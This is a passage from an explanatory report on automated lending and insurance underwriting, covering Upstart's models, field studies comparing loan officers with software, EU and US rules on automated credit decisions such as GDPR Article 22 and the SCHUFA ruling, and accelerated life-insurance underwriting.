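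The correction took time to work. Of the twelve quarterly groups of personal loans made from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, Upstart expects five to miss their target returns, including the first four. It expects the twelve groups together to return about 10.8% a year, in line with the target, but that average leaves out the loans made in 2021 and 2022. Upstart credits the later improvement to more cautious underwriting, a steadier economy and better models, but its figures can't show how much each contributed.

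The fully automated share of Upstart's loans rose from 69% in 2021 to 92% by mid-2025, so by the report's definition the company did not reverse its move away from human review.

### 2025: the model pulls back

Upstart's next problem began in its model. In the third quarter of 2025, applications rose by 30%, but the share that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, according to Fintool. (Upstart has since changed how it calculates this share.) The number of loans still grew to 428,000, but at the old rate Upstart would have made about 69,000 more.

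David Girouard, then Upstart's chief executive, said the models had responded to economic signals by "moderately reducing approvals and increasing interest rates", as quoted in Barchart's *5 insightful analyst questions from Upstart’s Q3 earnings call*. Both changes lower the share of applicants who take out a loan, since some are refused and others turn down a more expensive offer. Managers presented this as the system working as designed, according to AllMind's transcript of the call, *Q3 2025 Upstart Holdings Inc Earnings Call* (2025). PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* reported that on the same call the chief financial officer, Sanjay Datta, described the wider economy as favourable for credit.

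Upstart expects the loans it made in 2025 to meet their targets, but that wouldn't show whether its model was right to tighten lending. Those loans could meet their targets whether the model had turned away bad borrowers or good ones, because nobody lent to the people it refused. The tightening reached all applicants within one quarter. Revenue still grew, but Barchart reported that it fell slightly short of Wall Street's expectations.

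Upstart responded with new models. StatementDog's *Upstart Holdings Inc (UPST) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the next earnings call, reports that Upstart introduced Models 24 and 25 in the fourth quarter and expanded its training data to 100 million repayment events. Funding had held up this time, as 30 investors bought into an oversubscribed pool of Upstart loans in September. The share of loans approved automatically stayed at 91%.

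The economy was still holding Upstart back a year later. In November 2026 the company cut its revenue forecast for the year from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, and its new chief executive, Paul Gu, blamed the economy (FinancialContent, *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars*, 2026).

### Which loans need nobody

Full automation at these lenders mostly covers small, standard loans. The average loan on Upstart's platform in the first half of 2026 was about $7,800, and unsecured personal loans made up $2.7 billion of the $2.9 billion lent in the third quarter of 2025. Unsecured loans are easier to automate because there is no house to value or car to register. Upstart approved fewer than 1% of its home loans automatically in June 2025, according to PYMNTS, and 20% by October.

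People still decide how much is lent. Partner banks set the highest rate they will allow, investors choose the return they want and how many loans to buy, and in China the regulator limits how much of a bank's lending can go through partners. When investors bought fewer loans in 2022, less money was available for lending through Upstart, regardless of how many applicants its software rated creditworthy.

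## Experiments comparing loan officers with automated decisions

Upstart's results could not show whether its model was right to refuse more people in 2025, because nobody lent to them. The lack of repayment data on refused applicants also makes it hard to measure what a loan officer adds to an automated decision. Comparing a lender's results before and after it automates doesn't solve the problem, because other things change too, as they did at the car lender that Einav and colleagues studied.

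A few studies get closer to an answer. In two of them, the amount of human judgement varied at random across loans or lenders. Another compares the software's recommendations with lenders' decisions on the same mortgage applications.

### Applicants who never got a loan

Suppose 100 people apply to a bank for loans. Its officers approve 60, and six of those default. A researcher then runs the same applications through a model that would also have approved 60. The officers and the model approve 40 people in common, two of whom defaulted. The other four defaults came from the 20 people whom only the officers approved. The model avoids those four defaults, but it would have lent to 20 people whom the officers turned down. Nobody knows whether those 20 would have repaid, so whether the model would have had fewer defaults than the officers depends on what the researcher assumes about them.

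| Assumption about the 20 people only the model would approve | Defaults among them | Model's total | Officers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would repay as well as the 40 whom both approved | 1 | 3 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| They would default as often as the 20 whom only the officers approved | 4 | 6 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| The officers had spotted real problems in many cases | 8 | 10 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
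| The officers were right about every one of them | 20 | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 |

The first assumption favors the model. The 20 look as good on paper as the 40, but the officers may have seen something that the paper left out. Developers make the last assumption, which favors the officers, whenever they count a model's disagreements with past decisions as errors. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, point out that most lending data doesn't reveal good borrowers whom lenders rejected. Earlier research therefore concentrated on whether loan officers weed out bad borrowers and revealed little about the good ones they turn away.

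If a bank randomly assigns each application to a loan officer or to the model, both get a similar mix of applicants, and the bank can compare the profit each makes. To learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, it still has to lend to some of them. Suppose the model would approve 2,000 people whom the officers reject, and the bank lends to 200 of them at random. If 40 default, the default rate among all 2,000 would probably be between 14% and 26%. If a good loan earns $200 and a bad one costs $1,800, the bank loses $40,000 on the test.

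Freddie Mac's test of its underwriters avoided part of this problem because the company had already bought all the loans and could see what happened to the ones its reviewers rated poorly.

### Car loans assigned at random

*Rise of the Machines*, by the economists Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, is the clearest comparison of people with software. A large American car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 but kept its human underwriters and assigned each application to one or the other with equal probability. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

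Car dealers arranged the loans and then invited lenders to bid for them. The underwriters and the software both had to decide whether to bid and at what interest rate. The loans were risky, with rates averaging about 19%. The table gives profit as a percentage of the money the lender put in.

| | Human underwriters | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, all loans | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Share defaulting, all loans | 23.5% | 21.9% |
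| Profit, loans just under the 125% limit | 26.9% | 34.4% |
| Share defaulting within three years, loans just under the 125% limit | 21% | 13% |

The software charged 0.44 percentage points more interest on average than the loan officers did, but its loans had fewer defaults. Both made about the same number of loans, so the software's higher earnings per loan did not come simply from rejecting more applicants.

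The 125% limit in the table explains much of the underwriters' behavior. If a risky borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate, which made its bid less attractive to the dealer. Underwriters made unusually many loans just under the limit, to riskier borrowers than usual, and charged them less than the software did. Sasha Indarte, an economist at Wharton who discussed *Rise of the Machines* at a 2021 conference, noted that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. Underwriters were paid soon after winning a bid, even though the borrower might default years later.

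The underwriters also had cruder tools than the software. According to the online appendix to *Rise of the Machines*, they followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers and set a rate for each tier, while the software put the same kinds of facts into an equation. The lender might have closed part of the gap by changing the underwriters' guidelines or commissions, but the study cannot show how much.

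People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the software's advantage grew on loans whose outcomes were harder to predict. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to people's limited capacity to weigh many facts at once. Indarte asked whether complicated loans were also easier for underwriters to manipulate.

Borrowers were still repaying about 58,000 of the 140,000 loans, so the profit on those is partly an estimate. On the roughly 82,000 loans that had ended, the software's lead was similar, at 2.8 percentage points. The data left out rejected applicants, and Indarte wanted to see their characteristics to check that both sides had received similar applications. She also doubted that the result would carry over to lending that relies more on what an officer learns about the borrower, such as small-business loans.

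### Suppliers who could adjust the score

Suppliers often know their customers better than a car-loan underwriter knows a borrower. Many let business customers pay weeks after delivery, which is a short-term, interest-free loan. Credit2B, a platform for suppliers, rates these customers with a neural network and recommends a credit limit for each. In November 2018, it gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit based on their own knowledge.

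Suppliers with the slider departed 18% further from the recommendations than the others did. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend more overall. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among their customers than among other suppliers' customers, and their customers' credit scores rose two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

Costello and colleagues found that the improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. Extra discretion made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones that had accounts. Public information was probably enough for the model to assess those companies, whereas suppliers had unpublished information about the others.

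Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, however, those with the slider had more late payments. Their total orders also grew much faster than those of other suppliers, so they may have accepted more risk to win sales. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, so it could not account for the sales gained by taking more risk. *Machine plus man* (2020), the published version, reports stronger effects in competitive markets, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding on late payments.

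The experiment measured the effect of giving suppliers more discretion, and only for two months. Its designers acknowledge that it did not compare people with software. Every supplier used the model, and even before the slider, the average supplier's lending differed from the recommendation by 62%. The economists also did not register in advance which kinds of customers they would examine separately, so the social media result needs repeating. One of them, Anna Costello, sat on the platform's advisory board.

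### Mortgage denials and race

The car and supplier experiments measured financial results, but mortgage records can help show whether lending is less fair when people decide than when software does. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examines nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. Each record includes the recommendation of an automated underwriting system, usually Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's, and the lender's final decision.

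The automated systems don't take race into account, but they recommended against 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. Lenders and the automated systems disagreed on 15% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The next table shows the gap in lenders' denial rates between each group and White applicants, in percentage points, first overall and then among applicants who were similar in certain ways.

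| Comparison | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Also similar in credit score, debts, down payment, income, lender and place | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Accounting for the software's recommendation therefore removes more than half of the gap between Black and White applicants. Much of the next drop, from 4.3 to 2.0 points, reflects rules that lenders add to the software's, such as a higher minimum credit score. Lenders set these rules as policy and could keep them even without loan officers.

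Unequal treatment by people could therefore explain at most two percentage points of the gap in these data. Bhutta and colleagues think even this is too high. The software, which is not given applicants' race, recommended against Black applicants 1.5 percentage points more often than against White applicants with the same recorded characteristics, so the records must omit something relevant, such as savings. The unexplained gap was also largest at lenders that were strict with White applicants, and close to zero at the least strict lenders. Online lenders that had automated more of the process had a larger unexplained gap than other lenders, the opposite of what we would expect if biased officers caused it.

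The Boston Fed's study of early-1990s lending had found a gap of about eight points after similar adjustments. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* estimates that from 2009 to 2015, lenders who dealt with applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable White applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this research did not account for applicants' credit scores. The objection is strong, because Black applicants' scores in Bhutta and colleagues' own data averaged about 40 points lower than White applicants'.

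Their study cannot show whether any particular denial was a mistake, since nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have paid. It also tests only whether lenders treated similar applicants differently, and does not evaluate the lending criteria. It does find signs of unequal service, as Black borrowers were more likely than similar White borrowers to have a delayed closing or to redo their paperwork. For denials the study could not otherwise explain, lenders often cited incomplete applications or facts they couldn't verify, and applicants may need a person's help with both.

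### A lender that brought its officers back

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province. Loan officers made its loan decisions until 2020. From 2021 software alone decided every application, and in mid-2023 the company hired new officers and gave them the final say.

The company made this reversal in order to lend more. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults. Its software rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. Under the new arrangement, the software recommends approval or denial, along with an amount, interest rate and term. An officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour before deciding.

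The officers often overrode the software, which had recommended denying 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. The study compared the profit on each approved loan under the officer's terms and under the software's. Officers did better on 52% of loans, but on average their decisions lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. Results varied widely from loan to loan.

Chen and colleagues found that officers added more value when their notes recorded facts such as the state of the borrower's supply chain or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and at the end of the day on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse with unfamiliar industries, at peak hours, and in the half hour before dinner. The measures of complexity and fatigue explained more of the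 variation than those of private knowledge or bad incentives.

In July 2024 the company began to count the default rate explicitly when it evaluated officers. After that, private knowledge helped more and most of the bad incentives did less damage, but complexity and fatigue hurt more, perhaps because officers were trying to weigh more factors.

The profit figure covers only approved loans, so it leaves out the applicants, good and bad, whom officers refused against the software's advice. The figure also depends on what the company would otherwise have done with the money. A check that assumed the money would have gone into other loans gave similar results. If it would have sat idle, each profitable loan that an officer approved by overriding the software was worth more than the figure suggests.

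### Human review as a safeguard

The usual argument for keeping loan officers is that they have information the software lacks. Evidence from the supplier experiment and the Chinese lender supports this, though mainly for borrowers about whom there is little public information. The car underwriters, who worked from applications that dealers sent them, had less chance to learn anything extra.

People may also handle unusual cases better. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), a framework for supervising AI systems, would give the final decision on a bank loan to an officer who can consider a recent job change or temporary hardship. The evidence suggests this depends on why the case is unusual. An officer can help when the file omits an important fact, but the car underwriters and the Chinese officers both did worse when the file was complete and its facts pointed to different decisions.

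Conditions can also change after developers build a model. Khoei, a researcher at the University of Kentucky, suggests that underwriters protect lenders against such shocks, and tests this using the pandemic's effect on car loans. Lenders had chosen which loans to automate, however, so the two groups of borrowers may have differed in other ways. Wang, in *Can loan officers outperform computers*, an American Banker opinion piece, also argues for using officers alongside models. A lender can respond to a shock without reading individual applications, as banks did around 2001 by raising their cut-offs, but somebody has to notice that the model is wrong.

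The remaining argument for human sign-off is accountability, since an officer who signs a decision can be asked to explain it. Many laws depend on this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime for automated decisions relies on, and discusses what conditions the person must meet for it to work.

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight often fail. In his view, people generally cannot do what the rules expect of them, and their presence makes a flawed system look acceptable. He wants agencies to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. Countrywide's Hustle fits this argument, because clerks approved every loan but had neither the training nor the incentive to stop a bad one.

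An experiment by Green and Yiling Chen gives the argument some support. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, people who saw an algorithm's predictions about defendants predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. The review also cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, so the average leaves out useful differences between people.

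The lending evidence supports part of Green's case. On average, the Chinese officers did not improve the software's decisions, though they were willing to overrule it and so were not the passive reviewers he worries about. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is theoretical or uses artificial tasks, which makes tests on real loans especially valuable.

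In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of automatically accepting them, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). A lender deciding whether to keep its loan officers would also need to know how the software performs alone.

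## Legal limits on fully automated credit decisions

The Chinese lender rehired its loan officers to lend more, but a lender in the European Union may have to involve a person even if that isn't profitable. EU law restricts fully automated credit decisions, and an applicant refused by software can usually ask for a person to review the case. In the United States, a lender may let software make every decision, but it must give reasons for refusals and must not discriminate.

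### Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Thomas Helbing's legal guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the article with human dignity, since it protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

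There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A lender that relies on the contract or on the applicant's consent to justify a fully automated decision must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

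At a bank that uses two score cut-offs, Article 22 of the GDPR covers everyone below the lower one, who is refused automatically. Applicants between the two are referred to a loan officer, and their cases fall outside the article only if the officer really makes the decision. In 2018 guidance, EU privacy regulators required the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, so a bank could not avoid the article by having someone sign refusals without reading them.

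The contract exception covers automated processing only if it is necessary. According to the same guidance, such processing is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A bank that employed loan officers until last year would struggle to argue that it needs full automation to decide on a €2,000 loan.

In practice, Article 22 matters mainly for refusals, because few people contest an approval. It therefore offers little protection against the failures of the subprime years, when lenders approved too many loans.

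### The SCHUFA case

Article 22 applies to decisions, but in lending two companies often share the work of making one. The German credit bureau SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells this score to banks, which then decide whether to lend.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and she went to court in Wiesbaden.

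The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank might have to but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, and that the score in this case met the article's three conditions. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's ability to pay. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, produced that result automatically. The score also significantly affected the woman who had applied for a loan, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost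 all cases when the score is too low. The judges added that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another decide on the loan.

The EU Court of Justice also held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A credit score that lenders rely on heavily is therefore unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions covers it.

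The court did not put a number on "strongly". Suppose 100 people with scores below a bank's usual threshold apply for loans. If the bank refuses 97 of them, the score has in effect determined the outcome. If it looks at their income and savings and refuses 60, SCHUFA has a good argument that the bank decided. Berger and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction between American banks that decided small-business loans by a purchased score and those that used the score as one input among others.

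### What SCHUFA and Germany did next

On the day of the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. That position kept its scoring outside the ruling and gave lenders a reason to record the other facts they used. But a bank whose software combines the SCHUFA score with income and then refuses the applicant has still made its own automated decision under Article 22.

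Another question was whether German law authorised scoring. Germany's data protection act allows lenders to use scores under certain conditions, for example that the underlying data are demonstrably relevant and include more than addresses. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough, because the act regulates the use of scores but not their production.

In February 2024 the German government proposed a replacement that covered both. It would have banned scores based on names, social media data, home addresses or payments into and out of bank accounts. The bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed and Germany held an early election. The woman in the case had wanted to know what counted against her, and SCHUFA meanwhile announced a simpler score that consumers could calculate themselves from twelve published criteria.

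### Explanations and fines

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances too weak. The bureau, citing trade secrets, would not explain the result in any detail.

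The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to the data. Showing how much different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not. If a company claims that some information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

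German regulators have fined lenders for not adequately explaining automated refusals. In May 2023 the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after its software refused an online credit card application from a customer with a good SCHUFA score and a high regular income. When the customer asked why, the bank described its scoring only in general terms and would not give the reasons for this refusal, so the customer could not challenge them. In September 2025 the Hamburg commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining, when asked, why its software had refused card applications from several creditworthy people.

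Neither regulator objected to the use of software itself, and both fines were small by the standards of the GDPR, which allows penalties of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Fines outside credit can be far larger. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions.

### American refusal notices

American lenders do not have to offer a human review. Regulation B, which carries out the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse credit, they must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

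The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways for a lender that uses a scorecard to identify its reasons for denying credit. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each question with the average for people whose total score was at or slightly above the cut-off, and reports the questions with the largest shortfalls.

The invented scorecard in the history of credit scoring gave 36 points for owning a home, 32 for five years in the same job and 52 for having a bank account, with a cut-off of 57. Any two of the three are enough to pass. Suppose the comparison group consists of applicants who passed, with equal numbers holding each pair. A renter with a new job and a bank account scores 52 and is turned down.

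| Question | Average just above the cut-off | This applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 24 | 0 | −24 |
| Present job | 21 | 0 | −21 |
| Bank account | 35 | 52 | +17 |

The lender would report that the applicant does not own a home and has not been in the job long enough. Either owning a home or having been in the job longer would have been enough for approval, so here the notice is also a good guide to what to do. It is less helpful to a renter with a new job and no bank account, who scores 0. The largest shortfall is the bank account, but opening one would raise the score only to 52, and the lender would refuse again. Showing how different data would change the result, as the Court of Justice suggested, would have revealed that a bank account alone was not enough.

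Most newer models don't add up points, so lenders have to estimate how much each fact contributed, and different estimation methods can produce different reasons. In May 2022 the CFPB told lenders that using a model too complex to explain did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It added in September 2023 that a lender could not simply pick the closest reason from the regulator's sample form.

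### Apple Card

Apple introduced its credit card in August 2019, with Goldman Sachs as the lender. That November the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his own limit was ten times his wife's. Hansson wrote that Apple's customer service could only blame the algorithm, and that his wife's limit went up after his complaint spread.

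New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman's underwriting of nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their money can still have different credit records, for example if one has held the loans and cards while the other was only an authorised user. Goldman could give the investigators its reasons for the decisions that customers had complained about. The department criticised the poor customer service and lack of transparency.

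Refusal notices did little to help in this episode, because Regulation B generally does not treat a low limit as a refusal if the customer accepts and uses the card. Goldman therefore usually had no duty to send customers the reasons it had on file. After the publicity, it voluntarily added human review by offering to reconsider the limits of customers who provided more information.

The department found no discrimination after testing whether Goldman had treated women worse than men with similar credit records. It did not test whether those records understated how reliably women would repay, which Goldman could not have learned without lending more to them.

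### Earnest

Discrimination can also enter through the choice of data. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell. Earnest's model used the default rate of the college an applicant attended, which Campbell said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage to White applicants in both approvals and loan terms. A separate knockout rule rejected applicants without at least a green card.

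A college's default rate may well help to predict repayment, but the applicant cannot change it and may not know it. Campbell also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary decisions by its own staff, had not tested them for unequal results, and had given inaccurate reasons in some refusal notices. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and set up controls over its use of AI. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

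Much of the case rested on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody meant to discriminate. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority in enforcement, and that November the CFPB proposed revising Regulation B so that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would not cover it. Such a rule would not stop a state from enforcing its own consumer protection and civil rights laws, as Massachusetts did.

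The CFPB also withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 as part of a general retreat from guidance. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the Act and the regulation require it with or without a circular.

### European law in December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may make them. It would also have allowed a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

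In a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus proposal, EU privacy regulators asked for clearer wording (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also wanted to keep the prohibition on fully automated decisions in principle, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were also wary. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early Council text that dropped the proposed changes to the prohibition. The Council presidency then restored some of them. Its April 2026 explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), keeps the structure of the prohibition but clarifies that a company need not show that only software could have made the decision. A May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) retains the right to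 human intervention.

That clarification would settle the bank's problem with the €2,000 loan, because the bank could employ loan officers and still let software refuse applicants if it offered them a review. None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the European Parliament has not agreed its own and that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments.

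National laws implementing a revised EU directive on consumer credit were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, when a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for an explanation and a human review. Unlike Article 22, the directive also covers partly automated decisions, so a borrower need not prove how heavily the bank relied on a score.

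The EU's AI Act classes software that scores individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Its developers will have to check their data, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Lenders will have to assign competent staff to that oversight and assess the system's effect on people's rights. The Act does not require a person to approve each loan. These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the compromise text moved the start to 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave the changes final approval in June 2026.

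Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has gone further than the Commission proposed. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Since February 2026, British lenders have needed one of the three exceptions only if they use sensitive data. They must still inform the applicant and offer a human review. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved.

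### Does a right to human review change outcomes?

Neither the GDPR nor American law requires lenders to publish how many applicants ask for a review or how many succeed, so there is little direct evidence. The closest figures come from Britain. In 2011 its largest banks agreed to let small firms appeal against refused loans, whether the refusal came from a person or a score, and an independent reviewer, Russel Griggs, audited the process. In the first year, firms made roughly 2,000 appeals, and the banks reversed about 40% of those refusals.

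That does not mean 40% of all refusals were wrong, because firms with a strong case or new information were more likely to appeal. A reversal also shows only that the bank changed its decision, and the figures do not show whether the firms repaid. The experiments with loan officers found that people who overrule software do not reliably make better decisions.

The number of applicants who ask for a human review matters as much as the share who succeed. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 people a year, 2% of them ask for a review, and 40% of those succeed. The reviews reverse 80 decisions, or 0.8% of the refusals. If staff instead reviewed all 10,000 files and reversed only 5%, they would change 500 decisions. At $20 a file, review on request costs $4,000, or $50 per reversal, while reviewing every refusal costs $200,000, or $400 per reversal. Lenders therefore have good reason to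 prefer review on request, but it leaves out applicants who don't know they have the right to ask or who assume the software was correct.

A reviewer can help more people by finding a mistake that affects many files. If several applicants appeal because the software confused them with someone else at the same address, the lender can correct the data for everyone affected, including those who never complained.

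## Automated underwriting in insurance

An insurance underwriter decides whether to cover a person or a business, on what terms and at what price. The terms may exclude an existing back injury, for example. The price often depends on the risk class the underwriter chooses. In life insurance, the classes run from very healthy nonsmokers to people with serious illnesses, who pay far more. Putting a customer in too good a class can therefore be an expensive mistake, even if the underwriter was right to accept them.

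Insurers find out about such mistakes much later than lenders do. A credit card company knows within a year or two which customers have stopped paying, but a life insurer that sells a 20-year policy to a healthy 35-year-old may wait decades. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers and normally expects ten deaths a year. If poor underwriting raised the death rate by 15%, the average would rise to 11.5, but chance alone moves the yearly number up or down by about three. At a constant death rate, the extra deaths would take about 18 years to add up to twice the normal chance variation. The wait would be shorter because death rates rise as customers age, but by then the insurer would have sold many more policies on the same terms.

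### From medical exams to rule engines

Life insurers began screening applicants with medical exams in the 1860s, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Collecting and Applying Data to Reduce Risks*. After 1885 they added urine tests, which could reveal diabetes and kidney disease in people who seemed healthy. In 1903 the Actuarial Society of America published a study of pooled records from 38 companies, which suggested that insurers could accept many high-risk applicants if they charged enough.

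Oscar Rogers, the medical director of New York Life, and Arthur Hunter, an actuary there, developed a points system that they presented in 1919 (Gen Re, 2018). The score starts at 100, which represents average mortality. If an underwriter adds 40 points for being overweight and subtracts 15 for a good family history, the total is 125, which means 25% more deaths than average. Fair, Isaac's first credit scorecards worked in much the same way almost forty years later.

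The first attempts to automate underwriting failed. Celent's *Life Insurance Automated Underwriting* attributes the failures to expert systems that needed special hardware and did not let underwriters see or change the rules. The rule engines that followed were more successful. *Automated Life Underwriting*, a 2009 survey by Batty and Kroll, found that 29% of 87 American and Canadian life insurers had an automated system. That figure probably overstates the industry's use because insurers chose whether to respond. Nearly all the systems copied the insurer's own guidelines, as Countrywide's CLUES had copied its underwriters, and only one insurer reported using a predictive model.

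The automated underwriting systems decided an average of 41% of the cases they handled without an underwriter, but some insurers let them decide every case and others none. The systems decided a smaller share at insurers that put more of their applications through them, probably because insurers that used them sparingly gave them the simple cases.

### Skipping the exam

Insurers that adopted rule engines mostly kept the medical exam. In 2012 the first American insurers began to waive it for some applicants, an approach called accelerated underwriting. The applicant fills in a form, usually online, and the insurer looks up prescriptions, driving records and the medical information that other insurers have reported to an industry database. If these records look good, the insurer makes an offer without a physical exam or blood and urine samples. Most other applicants go through the traditional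 process.

Insurers now rely on records instead of a medical exam to verify what applicants say about their weight, smoking and health, much as Fannie Mae accepted lighter proof of employment for some borrowers. *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023) found that the average upper limit on an accelerated policy was $2.1 million, up from $800,000 in a 2019 survey. Several insurers raised their limits because the pandemic had made exams hard to arrange. They kept the higher limits afterwards, according to Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results*, which puts the average at $2.5 million.

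Most accelerated decisions still involve a person. In a survey of 27 insurers by Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), the average rate of acceleration with no underwriter review was 11%. The insurers predicted that software alone would underwrite 49% of their life business by 2030. That looks ambitious, since overall acceleration rates had barely changed since 2020. Munich Re suggests that rates stayed flat because better data now reveals more health problems, and because some insurers limit quick offers to guard against applicants who lie.

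Software has also taken over some of the risk judgement. *Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* (Maier, Carlotto and colleagues, 2019) describes a score built at MassMutual that outperformed traditional underwriting by 6% when both were measured against claims. MassMutual says human underwriters still help decide who qualifies for its accelerated programme.

### Random holdouts

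Deaths come too slowly to show whether an accelerated programme works, so insurers test its decisions instead. In a random holdout, the insurer picks some applicants who qualified to skip the exam and puts them through full underwriting anyway. One insurer in Klein and Li's survey did this for every tenth case below $1 million and every fifth case above it. This is cheaper than a lender's test of its refusals because the insurer pays only for the exam, though the applicant waits longer and may be annoyed.

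Insurers use the results to estimate mortality slippage, the extra deaths in a class that occur because some people were wrongly placed in it. The table applies Klein and Li's method to the average results that 15 insurers expected for 2022.

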